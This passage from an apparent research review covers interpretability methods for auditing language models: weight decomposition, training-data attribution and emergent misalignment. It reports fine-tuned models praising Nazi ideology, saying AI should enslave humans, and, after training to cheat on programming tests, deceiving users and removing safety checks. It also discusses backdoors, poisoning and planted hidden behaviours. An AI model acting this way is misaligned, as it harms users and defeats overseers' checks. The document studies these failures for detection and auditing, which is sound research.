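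VPD assumes that few parts matter at any token and that rank-one matrices are suitable building blocks. A rank-one part still reads along one direction and writes along another, much as a transcoder feature does. The team also concedes that it has no general measure of how simple a part's computation is, and that its penalties are only a substitute.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) raise a related concern that a learned decomposition may reflect its own training objective and not the model's computation. They avoid decomposition and instead set one weight to zero, find the words whose predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule on new text.

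This worked for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two models trained to have nearly all weights at zero, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Reading weights one by one is therefore unrealistic for the models people use, and some form of decomposition seems necessary. Researchers then have to address the concern about its objective with outside tests, such as the attention experiment.

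VPD also shares several ingredients with the activation-based tools it might be used to check, most importantly the data. The importance function reads activations, and VPD learns its parts by running the model on ordinary text. If that text never contains the trigger for a backdoor, the weights behind the backdoor are still in the sum, but nothing in training pushes VPD to separate them from the rest. They could be in the remainder or among the roughly 29,000 parts that VPD hardly ever marks as needed. An SAE trained on the same text would probably have no feature for the trigger either. In the backdoor experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, comparing weights often worked without the trigger because the original model served as a reference for locating the backdoor, which a decomposition of a single model lacks.

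Like many activation-based studies, VPD judges importance by ablation, which means deleting something and observing the effect. This can miss a backup mechanism. If either of two parts could produce an answer alone, VPD can mark only one as needed, and its penalty on importance encourages this. Disabling that part might then leave the behaviour unchanged.

Like transcoder studies, the VPD study uses gradients to trace how one part affects another. Gradients measure the effect of a very small change, so they can seriously underestimate the effect of deleting a part when an attention head already focuses almost entirely on one token. Transcoder and VPD diagrams could therefore both leave out the same connection.

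The labels come from a language model too. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the labels for two query parts missed the obvious pattern that the parts respond mainly just after the start of a text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results show how misleading an untested label can be. In one of the ordinary models, 12% of weights had a rule that fitted the text the language model had used to write it. Only 5% had a rule that fitted new text, and 0.4% had one that passed the strictest test, which used ten further samples.

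### Tying weight parts to activation features

VPD's demonstration used a very small model. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai report that VPD works poorly on larger models. They attribute this partly to the training signal, which has to travel back from the final output through every later layer, and partly to the number of possible decompositions. Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), uses activation features to narrow the choice.

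ASPD trains an encoder, like that of an SAE, on the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Each feature has its own rank-one weight part. When feature c is active, its gate g_c is 1 and its part is switched on. Otherwise the gate is 0. For an input x, the parts together produce

ŷ = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Training makes ŷ match the matrix's real output, y = Wx, while the same features also have to reconstruct the residual stream:

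loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

Here r is the residual-stream activation, r̂ is its reconstruction from the features, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. On average, 32 features are active at each token. The first term compares outputs at the matrix itself, so the signal does not have to pass through the rest of the model.

ASPD drops VPD's tests with random and adversarial masks and its requirement that the parts add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues found that these had mixed effects on VPD and generally made a transcoder worse. They still think the mask tests may provide parts that can be removed in any combination, which they consider important.

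Without those requirements, ASPD is close to a transcoder. Removing the term that reconstructs the residual stream, and making each part read the same direction as the encoder, turns it into a transcoder for a single matrix. This unifies the two approaches, as Cao and colleagues say. But it also means that ASPD's parts are weights in a looser sense than VPD's, because they approximate what the matrix does on the training text and don't have to be pieces of the matrix.

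The team compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models, using an intruder test. The test gives a language model four passages on which one part is active and one passage on which a different part is active, and the model has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
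| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, counting only importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

On Gemma-2-2B, ASPD scores 0.62 and VPD does no better than chance. VPD's parts on that model also overlapped heavily in the words that activated them. The filter used in the last row, which Bushnaq and colleagues had found to improve VPD's scores, makes little difference on the two larger models. However, VPD's developers did not run these tests, which used the same VPD loss weights on all three models, and each comparison covers a single matrix. Better tuning of VPD might narrow the gap. On Qwen-3-8B, the simpler transcoder did as well as ASPD, so tying the parts to residual-stream features does not always account for the higher score.

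The intruder test also measures something different for each method. For VPD, the score shows whether a part is needed on similar kinds of text. For ASPD, a part is active whenever its feature is active, so the score mainly reflects whether the encoder has learned a coherent activation feature, which SAEs already do well. A high ASPD score does not show that the associated weights do anything related to the feature's meaning.

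### What independence ASPD gives up, and a partial replacement

ASPD is a joint method, because one encoder defines both the activation features and when the weight parts operate. If the encoder splits a concept into two features for no good reason, ASPD will also learn two weight parts. An investigator might take the matching split in the activations and weights as confirmation, although both come from the same mistake. The same agreement between VPD and a separately trained SAE would be better evidence, even though those two methods have much in common.

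To make the check more independent, Cao and colleagues trained another SAE on the matrix's output without using any of ASPD's features. For each weight part, they estimated which feature of this SAE it affected most. A language model then compared example passages for the part and the feature, and scored the pair 3 if their meanings were similar, 2 if it was unsure and 1 if they differed. They subtracted the score for random pairs to correct for the model being too generous or too strict.

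ASPD scored 1.02 on GPT-2 small, 0.30 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.61 on Qwen-3-8B, while VPD scored 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17 on the same models. A score of zero would mean no better than random pairing. This is better evidence for ASPD than the intruder test, because the separate SAE could have shown that a part active on one subject writes information about another. The match was weakest on Gemma, the model with ASPD's most striking intruder result.

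The team also deleted parts from the matrix and measured how the separate SAE's features changed. On Qwen-3-8B, deleting the ASPD parts thought to affect a particular feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as much as deleting random parts did. For VPD the ratio was 0.9. Even with ASPD, only about 5% of the total change was in the target feature, averaged over deletions of up to 50 parts, and the rest was spread across thousands of other features. This may be because deleting a part from the weights removes it at every token, including those where ASPD's gate would have kept it switched off. ASPD's training doesn't test this kind of deletion.

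The check is partial because the second SAE uses the same sparsity rule as the first and is trained on the same collection of text. If sparse dictionaries tend to divide concepts in a particular way, both SAEs will probably do it, and comparing them will not reveal the problem.

A comparison with earlier work avoids some of this overlap. In 2022, Wang and colleagues intervened on activations, without sparse dictionaries, to map the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 of the model's main matrices and looked for parts that matched the known roles of the heads. In a head known to detect repeated words, they found a part that responds to repeated names. This part also ranked first among the head's parts when they tested them on random tokens repeated in a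 shuffled order. In a later head, which helps the model avoid answering "John", deleting one pair of parts from the weights largely removed the attention to the second "John".

The deletions are good evidence that those parts affect attention as described. The match with the 2022 map is weaker evidence that ASPD would find an unknown mechanism, because the researchers already knew which heads and words to examine. The parts were also less specific than the known mechanism. None represented Mary in particular, and several seemed to represent the same thing, a word that follows a name. Cao and colleagues say this duplication may be feature splitting, the problem that VPD's mask tests prevent.

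Neither team tested its method on a model with a planted behaviour, and the size of the models used for such tests would be an obstacle. ASPD needed two billion tokens of text for one of the roughly 250 matrices in Qwen-3-8B, and the SAE for checking that matrix needed another 500 million. The AuditBench models, which have planted behaviours, are nearly nine times as large as Qwen-3-8B.

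## Tracing behaviour to training examples

Comparing or splitting weights can show what a model learned, but not which training examples it learned from. Training-data attribution estimates how the finished model would differ if a particular example had been missing. An auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour because of some SAE features would learn a lot if a separate analysis of the training data led to the same suspicion. In the 2025 hidden-objective game, Anthropic's agent searched the training data and read activations within one investigation, which mixed the two kinds of evidence. Several methods from 2026 combine them more closely by tracing an attention head or a set of SAE features back to the data, which makes the results more specific but less useful as an independent check.

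### Estimating the effect of one example

The direct way to find out what an example did is to remove it and train again. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its N training examples. Suppose one example, z, gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + …] + ε L(z, θ)

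Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/N.

At the old minimum the average loss is flat, so at first only the extra term moves the weights. As they move, the average loss rises and pushes back, and it pushes back harder in directions where it curves sharply. A matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, records this curvature. The weights settle where the two pushes balance:

H Δθ + ε ∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

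Multiplying by the gradient of some quantity f, such as the log-probability of a refusal, gives the effect on that quantity for each unit of ε:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that f can be anything that varies smoothly with the weights. It can therefore be a measurement inside the model instead of an output.

In a simple case, a model has two weights and 100 training examples. The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them, and raising either weight by one unit raises f by one. Example A has the gradient (−4, 0), so training on it raises the first weight. Example B has the gradient (0, −2), so training on it raises the second.

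Influence of A = −(1, 1) · (−4/4, 0) = 1

Influence of B = −(1, 1) · (0, −2/0.5) = 4

Removing A should lower f by about 0.01, and removing B should lower it by about 0.04. A has the larger gradient, but the rest of the data constrains the first weight tightly, so removing A changes that weight less.

A method called TracIn needs less computation and leaves out the curvature. It multiplies the gradient of a training example by the gradient of the test examples at several saved stages of training, scales each product by the learning rate, and adds them up. At a single stage of the two-weight model, ignoring the learning rate, A would score 4 and B 2. TracIn and the influence function rank A and B in opposite orders because TracIn measures the immediate effect of a training step, while an influence function estimates where training would end up. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang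 and Hullman, 2026) uses a version of TracIn to discard a model's less useful reasoning attempts during training.

A language model has too many weights for H to be computed in full. A single 768 by 768 weight matrix has about 590,000 weights, so its part of H has about 348 billion entries. Chen and colleagues use a standard approximation, EK-FAC, which starts by assuming that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. This part of H then reduces to two matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients, with about 1.2 million entries between them, and it can be inverted by inverting those two. Because the assumption often gives the wrong amount of curvature, EK-FAC keeps the resulting directions but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the gradients of individual examples.

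### Testing an estimate by retraining

Retraining without an example tests an estimate well because it uses neither the formula nor the approximation of H. In the two-weight model, it would confirm the estimates almost exactly if the loss is a simple bowl and training reaches the bottom. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, explain that language models meet neither condition. Their loss has many valleys, and developers stop training before the loss settles. Attribution scores can therefore disagree with retraining results and change with the model's depth and width or the order of its training data.

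Retraining is also noisy, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. A score from one run may therefore reflect random variation as well as the effect of the example. Suppose that removing example B lowers f by 0.04 on average, but f has a standard deviation of 0.4 between otherwise identical runs. Researchers would need 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to bring the standard error of the estimated effect down to 0.02, half the effect's size. This takes too much compute for a large model, so researchers usually remove a whole group of high-scoring examples and look for a larger effect.

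Removing a group of examples shows whether the scores are right overall, but not whether they rank individual examples correctly. Researchers also need a control in which they remove the same number of random examples, since any removal changes the amount of training and often the mix of data. A negative result is harder to interpret, because if two groups of examples each teach the same behaviour, removing one may leave the behaviour unchanged.

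### Attributing attention heads to data

Chen and colleagues applied influence functions to parts of a model that researchers already understood fairly well. Their main case was the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" occurs again, the head raises the probability that "B" comes next.

They set f to the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token, measured on random sequences that repeat, and restricted the gradients and H to the head's own weights. The result estimates which training examples strengthened this head, rather than which ones improved the model's predictions in general. It leaves out indirect effects, such as an example that strengthens an earlier head that the induction head relies on.

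The test models came from Pythia, a family of small language models with public training data in a known order. Chen and colleagues retrained four of them, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, through the period when induction heads form. They either blocked learning from the highest-scoring examples or repeated those examples, changing at most 10% of the data. Blocking the examples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random examples had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the scores identified examples that influenced how the heads formed.

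Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, including XML files, mathematical markup, database rows and repeated meaningless strings such as "Aczg". This makes sense for a head that continues repeated patterns. But the heads ended up about equally strong whether or not the researchers changed the data, and they kept developing when the researchers blocked 95% of the examples during part of the critical period. The high-scoring examples therefore affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed. An auditor who asked which examples were responsible for the head would get a list, even though ordinary text would have produced the head anyway.

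The attribution depends on the interpretation of the head, which defined f, so the two are not separate evidence. The retraining test does not remove this dependence, because Chen and colleagues judged the retrained models by a related score, based on where the head attends in repeated text. Even if they had misunderstood the head's role in the model, the same training examples would still have changed that score.

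Chen and colleagues also measured one effect beyond the head, in-context learning, which is the ability to use earlier text. They used a common measure, how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the first 50. In-context learning improved when they repeated the high-scoring examples and worsened when they blocked them. They take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. However, repetitive text could improve the heads and in-context learning separately, and they acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Disabling the head in the retrained model would help to separate the two explanations.

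Chen and colleagues also asked a language model to describe patterns in the 2,000 top examples for the smallest model and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding the generated text raised the induction score by 10–16% in all four models. Text based on the 160-million-parameter model's own top examples raised that model's score by only 2.6%, while text based on the smallest model's examples raised it by 9.8%. The researchers conclude that the same kinds of data drive induction heads at every model size. Another possibility is that the scores for the larger model were less accurate.

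### Attributing a regression on SAE features

Researchers rarely know which attention heads produce a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) avoid this problem in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. Their method, SMDA, fits a simple statistical model of the behaviour and traces changes in that model to training examples.

They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on activations from one layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They kept the 75 features whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. For each of several thousand evaluation prompts, they recorded the features' activations, X, and the log-probability Y that the model would begin its answer with "I can't". Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, then gave each feature a coefficient:

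W = U⁻¹XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

The constant λ sets how strongly the regression penalizes large coefficients. A positive coefficient means the feature predicts refusal after accounting for the other features.

SMDA then takes one training pair, consisting of a prompt and a desired answer, and makes a single training step on it. The step changes the feature activations by ΔX and the log-probabilities by ΔY. To a close approximation, the coefficients change by

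ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY − ΔU W) + U⁻¹XᵀΔY, where ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX

The part with ΔX and ΔU comes from changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the part with ΔY comes from changes in how likely it is to refuse. Habibi and colleagues measure both changes directly and do not need H. But this means SMDA estimates the effect of one extra step on a pair, not the effect of leaving that pair out of training.

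Suppose there is one prompt and one feature with an activation of 2, the log-probability of refusal is −4, and λ is zero. The coefficient is −4/2, or −2. If a training step raises the log-probability to −3.6, the coefficient becomes −1.8. If a step instead raises the activation to 2.2 and leaves the log-probability unchanged, the coefficient also becomes about −1.8. SMDA would record a shift towards refusal in both cases, although in the second case the model is no more likely to refuse than before. The split is therefore needed to interpret the result.

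Habibi and colleagues analysed 200 training pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. One feature, which responded to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, predicted compliance because the model often failed to refuse such requests. Both kinds of training pair changed the feature's activation by similar amounts, but the refusals did more to raise the log-probability of refusing, which explains their greater effect on the feature's coefficient. A single pair could also affect several features. For example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog shifted a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as expected, but it also shifted the religious and ethnic feature towards refusal and a copyright feature towards compliance.

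### How errors in the SAE reach the attribution

SMDA attributes changes in the regression, so it can be no more accurate than the regression. On a natural mix of harmful prompts, the regression was 67.3% accurate at predicting whether the model refused, while always guessing refusal would have been 62.6% accurate. With harmless prompts included, the regression was 69.6% accurate, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. If a training pair affects refusal through something the 75 features don't represent, the ΔX part misses it.

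An SAE feature that combines unrelated subjects causes a different error. One of the 75 features activates on both requests for conspiracy stories and office email, but the regression gives it only one coefficient. If a training pair about email shifted that coefficient, the pair would appear to affect conspiracy requests too. The feature labels are also uncertain. Two researchers checked 25 of them and gave an average score of about 0.76 out of 1.

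The regression can also introduce an error that affects every training pair's score. On the natural mix of harmful prompts, the largest coefficient, +5.12, is for a vague feature for general informational requests. In the raw data, this feature is associated with compliance, not refusal. Habibi and colleagues think its coefficient serves to offset the many negative ones. SMDA calculates each pair's total influence by multiplying the change in each coefficient by the coefficient itself and adding the results, so the doubtful feature counts for more than any other whose coefficient changes by the same amount.

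This total is also easy to misread, because it is positive when a pair strengthens the existing coefficients, whether those are positive or negative. For example, raising a coefficient from −3.1 to −3.0 lowers the total, even though it makes the feature less favourable to compliance. The scores also depend on the choice of evaluation prompts. With samples of only 2,000 harmful prompts, even the direction of the average difference between refusal pairs and compliance pairs varied between samples.

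SMDA is a joint method because the SAE supplies the features, the regression and much of the measured effect. If an auditor found the warthog pair with SMDA and then saw the violence feature change in the same SAE, the agreement would provide no further evidence.

Retraining could have provided outside evidence, and Habibi and colleagues ran a preliminary test. They fine-tuned the model separately on all 200 pairs, on those left after a numerical rule removed 86, and on those left after human reviewers removed 34. The reviewers removed a pair if none of the ten features it affected most was both relevant to the prompt and moving in the expected direction. A language model then judged answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

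| Fine-tuning data | Refusals among training pairs | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 50% | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 removed by the rule | 46% | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 34 removed after review | 40% | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Removing pairs after human review improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over training on all the data, almost entirely because the model refused fewer harmless prompts. But all 34 removed pairs were refusals, and a model that sees fewer refusals in training will probably refuse less. Across the training conditions, the smaller the share of refusals in the data, the fewer harmless prompts the model refused, so that share alone might explain the gain. Habibi and colleagues say that the test needs a comparison with random removal, more than one training run per condition, and evaluation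 prompts that were not used to choose the pairs. Without these, the result is weak evidence that SMDA identifies harmful training examples.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Researchers can also use interpretability before training to describe what a dataset is likely to teach. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. The study uses Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a public collection of such pairs. Its method compares SAE features in the preferred and rejected answers, assuming that DPO will strengthen whatever distinguishes them. It does not estimate the influence of individual examples.

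They first clustered features that tend to be active together. In one analysis, they grouped the answer pairs by the topics in both answers, ignoring which answer was preferred, and looked for groups where a feature cluster appeared unusually often in the preferred answers. In the other, they grouped the prompts and looked for features that the preferences rewarded on particular kinds of prompt. They then trained the model and measured how the features in its answers changed.

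Predictions from the analysis by answer topic explained about 90% of the variation in those changes (R² = 0.9), and predictions from the analysis by prompt explained 58%. The lower figure is unsurprising because many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both comparisons test whether patterns in the data carry over to the trained model, but the predictions and outcomes depend on the same SAE and on prompts from the same collection. The correlation could be just as high if a feature had the wrong label or the SAE had no feature for some behaviour.

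Bhalla and colleagues also tested some predictions without the SAE. The features suggested that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and standard safety benchmarks confirmed that the model became less resistant to them after DPO. Narrower behaviours also increased as predicted, such as flattering users who propose speculative physics and adding web links to answers on sensitive subjects. These tests are much stronger evidence than the correlations, since the benchmark scores or link counts could have shown the predictions to be wrong. But the team chose these cases because they were striking, so the results don't show how often such predictions fail.

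The next step was to change what the model could learn. Filtering removes examples or tokens that show an unwanted feature. Reward shaping leaves the data alone and subtracts a multiple of the feature's score s from the reward r:

r′ = r − λs

Adding the score instead strengthens a wanted feature. The team also tried steering activations during training, and asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompt so the model would not learn to show it by default.

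In a test on formatting, the team tried to prevent the model from learning to overuse bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or dashes. They counted these with a simple text search, so the results did not depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature. Removing tokens and reshaping the reward worked best, often returning the rates to about their pre-DPO levels. However, suppressing one kind of formatting usually suppressed the others too. SAE features were more selective than linear probes but had less effect on the intended target. The SAE may have split bold type into several narrower features, and the intervention may have covered only some of them.

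The team tested safety on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt gave no consistent benefit, and the team left it out of the published comparison.

The narrower behaviours were harder to prevent. The best intervention reduced all four that the team targeted, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically reliable. For fan fiction with questionable themes, the team deleted the examples that matched a set of text patterns, and DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. The deleted examples may still have contributed to it. The patterns may have missed some examples, and DPO may have strengthened what the model had already learned from a much larger group of similar stories, which the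 team found in the data from an earlier training stage. An audit of the latest dataset alone would have found some of the relevant examples, but it would have been wrong to treat them as the whole cause.

### A separate test and its cost

None of these three studies compares an attribution with a separately obtained interpretability result, because in each, a head or a group of SAE features determined what the researchers looked for in the data. An independent check could use two teams. One would calculate influence scores for an output, such as the probability of refusal, without looking inside the model. The other would study activations or weights and predict which training examples were responsible, without seeing the scores. Researchers would then retrain the model under four conditions, each leaving out a different set of examples: those both teams chose, those only the first team chose,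 those only the second team chose, and an equal number of random examples. If removing the examples both teams chose had the largest effect per example, agreement between the methods would have been informative.

Five runs for each of those four conditions and five on the full data would make 25 training runs. That is practical for fine-tuning on a few hundred pairs, but not for training a large model from scratch. Chen and colleagues retrained only models of up to 160 million parameters. They also calculated scores for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but could only judge whether the top examples looked plausible.

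Calculating the scores also takes a lot of computation. An influence function needs a gradient for every training example it ranks. This was too much computation for Chen and colleagues to do on all of Pythia's training data, so they examined only the period when the heads formed. For each pair, SMDA needs a training step and then another pass over the evaluation prompts, so 200 pairs and 5,000 prompts require a million prompt evaluations. Bhalla and colleagues' feature analysis makes its predictions without gradients, but testing each intervention requires another training run.

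Ley and colleagues speed up tracing by building a different kind of model, which forms much of each prediction from a few learned prototypes that stay close to real training examples. They report attribution about 500 times as fast as standard gradient methods for the same memory use, in models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. But a developer has to choose this design before training, and the same prototypes are used to explain an output and to trace it to the training data, so neither can be used to check the other.

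All of these methods need the training data. Outside auditors rarely have it, and a developer may supply the fine-tuning data but not the much larger dataset used earlier in training. In the fan-fiction case, most of the relevant examples were in an earlier dataset, so an auditor who had only the fine-tuning data could be misled.

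## Emergent misalignment seen from four sides

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers have studied it through the model's outputs, activations, weights and training data. The researchers who discovered it had not tried to plant the broad misbehaviour, so it is closer to a natural fault than the secrets and loyalties planted in the auditing games, although the narrow training data were still artificial.

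### The behaviour and its controls

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model, gave them about half the time.

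The 20% comes from eight questions that the team had selected. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions, fixed in advance. In both cases a language model judged the answers for harm and coherence, so that nonsense would not count as misalignment.

In the original 2025 report, Betley, Tan and colleagues ruled out simple explanations with three control groups. One set of models learned from secure code, another learned to comply with harmful requests, and a third learned from the same insecure code after a user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None became broadly misaligned. The team did ten training runs with insecure code and six for each control, so one unlucky run cannot explain the difference. The third control is the most informative because only the apparent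 intent differs. The team concluded that the model picks up the intent its training answers imply.

The format of the question also affects misalignment. In a second experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on number sequences full of values such as 666, written by a model instructed to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same layout as the training data. Similarly, models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in a Python template.

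### Persona features

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o's activations. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might draw out misalignment. They took the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most and steered the original model with each. Adding any one of ten features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned, while at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

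The most powerful of the ten, which the team named the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play an unrestricted character. Several others concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character when it was first trained on general text. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model imitate them more, including their other behaviour.

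Steering is good evidence that these features can produce misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through them, especially since the team chose the ten features with the same questions and grader it used to measure their effects. Separately, the team looked at reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. Written reasoning may not describe a model's real computation, but this evidence doesn't depend on the choice of SAE or on how its features were labelled.

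The features partly replicate in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned models with models trained on good advice in the same field, to exclude changes due to the subject alone. In four open models from three families, they tested 126 features that looked relevant and found 25 that induced misalignment when used for steering. The strongest raised the misalignment rate to 62% in Gemma 3 27B, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never had an effect. But the size of a feature's increase during training did not predict how well it worked for steering, so an auditor could not have relied on ranking features by that increase alone.

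### Did the features give an earlier warning?

Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the score on the behavioural test was still 0%. Because these were different models trained on different mixtures, the result shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural test does, not that it responds earlier in training.

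This warning may not have been better than a behavioural one. A score based on sampled answers stays at zero until a bad answer appears, whereas an activation can rise by any amount. Betley and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigns to misaligned answers, which is a behavioural measure under the definition used here and can detect smaller changes. The fairest comparison would be between the feature and that probability.

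A second case involved GPT-4o models trained to cheat on programming tests. They scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active in them than in a model trained not to cheat. This higher activity was a valid warning, because the cheating models were more willing to deceive users and remove safety checks in other behavioural tests. An auditor who had run only the main test would have learned more from the feature than one who had also run the others.

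The feature can probably also give false positives. Vetter and colleagues trained models on web documents that strongly activated the persona features. Activation rose after training for 21 of 23 features, but where they tested behaviour, the models became incoherent, not reliably misaligned. A rise may therefore show only that the training text contained villains or sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues also started from a known behaviour and questions that brought it out. In a partial test without that knowledge, they ranked features by how much their activation increased on the training data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone would have had to recognise that these features mattered, which was the step that often failed in AuditBench.

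### How small a change to the weights is enough

Turner and colleagues studied the weight changes behind emergent misalignment by making them as small as possible. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's group produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with a rank-one change in Qwen2.5-14B, using risky financial advice.

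A rank-one change consists of one input pattern and one output direction. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, as wide as Qwen2.5-14B's residual stream, that is 10,240 numbers, compared with about 26 million for an unrestricted change. It seems unlikely that so few numbers could store separate bad answers about medicine, politics and crime. The change probably uses something the model had already learned, as the persona explanation requires. The experiment doesn't identify what that is, and ordinary fine-tuning may use more than one direction.

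In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misbehave, and removing it from several separately trained models made them behave better. Directions from different models were also alike, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Nadaf later measured a similarity of 0.90 between separately trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.11 for a chance baseline.

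In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether separately trained models also share attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and ranked 368 heads in each model by how far they moved its activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing each model's top five with the original model's versions reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9%, from 50.7% to 12.5% and from 41.7% to 11.1%. Replacing random heads in the same layers did much less. However, they found the misalignment direction in every model with the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, and tested the replacements on only nine questions.

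### How much bad data it takes, and how much good data undoes it

Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) contained subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75% (4,500). They warn that these are not safe limits, since other researchers have changed models' behaviour by poisoning much smaller shares of the training data.

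Further training on good data quickly reversed much of the effect. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, the team trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples per step. Secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% (a single ambiguous case), and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. A broader set of tests showed that some misbehaviour remained above its original level even after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, even though its broad misalignment had largely disappeared.

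Rao and colleagues at first found a similarly fast recovery, after 40 examples of safe financial advice. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again. This does not overturn the GPT-4o result, which used other data, but researchers need to control for answer length before they attribute a recovery to the content of the advice.

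Language models wrote almost all of the harmful training sets, and human writing has not had the same effect. Wang and colleagues found less than 1% misalignment after training on human-written data, once they excluded models that had become too incoherent. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the persona features and found fictional villains, domination and accounts of abuse. Training on tidied versions of this text also did not produce coherent misalignment. When a language model used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the misalignment rate in Gemma 3 27B rose to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for random documents. The subject of the text therefore matters, but so does either the text's form or the style of the model that wrote it.

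These two results on human writing come from different teams, models and texts, so their agreement is fairly good evidence about fine-tuning on human data. However, both teams relied on questions from Betley and colleagues and on language-model judges. Vetter and colleagues' search does not show which documents a model originally learned its villain characters from, because it used a public collection in place of the models' undisclosed training data and measured activations without estimating any document's influence.

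### What each line of evidence supports

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
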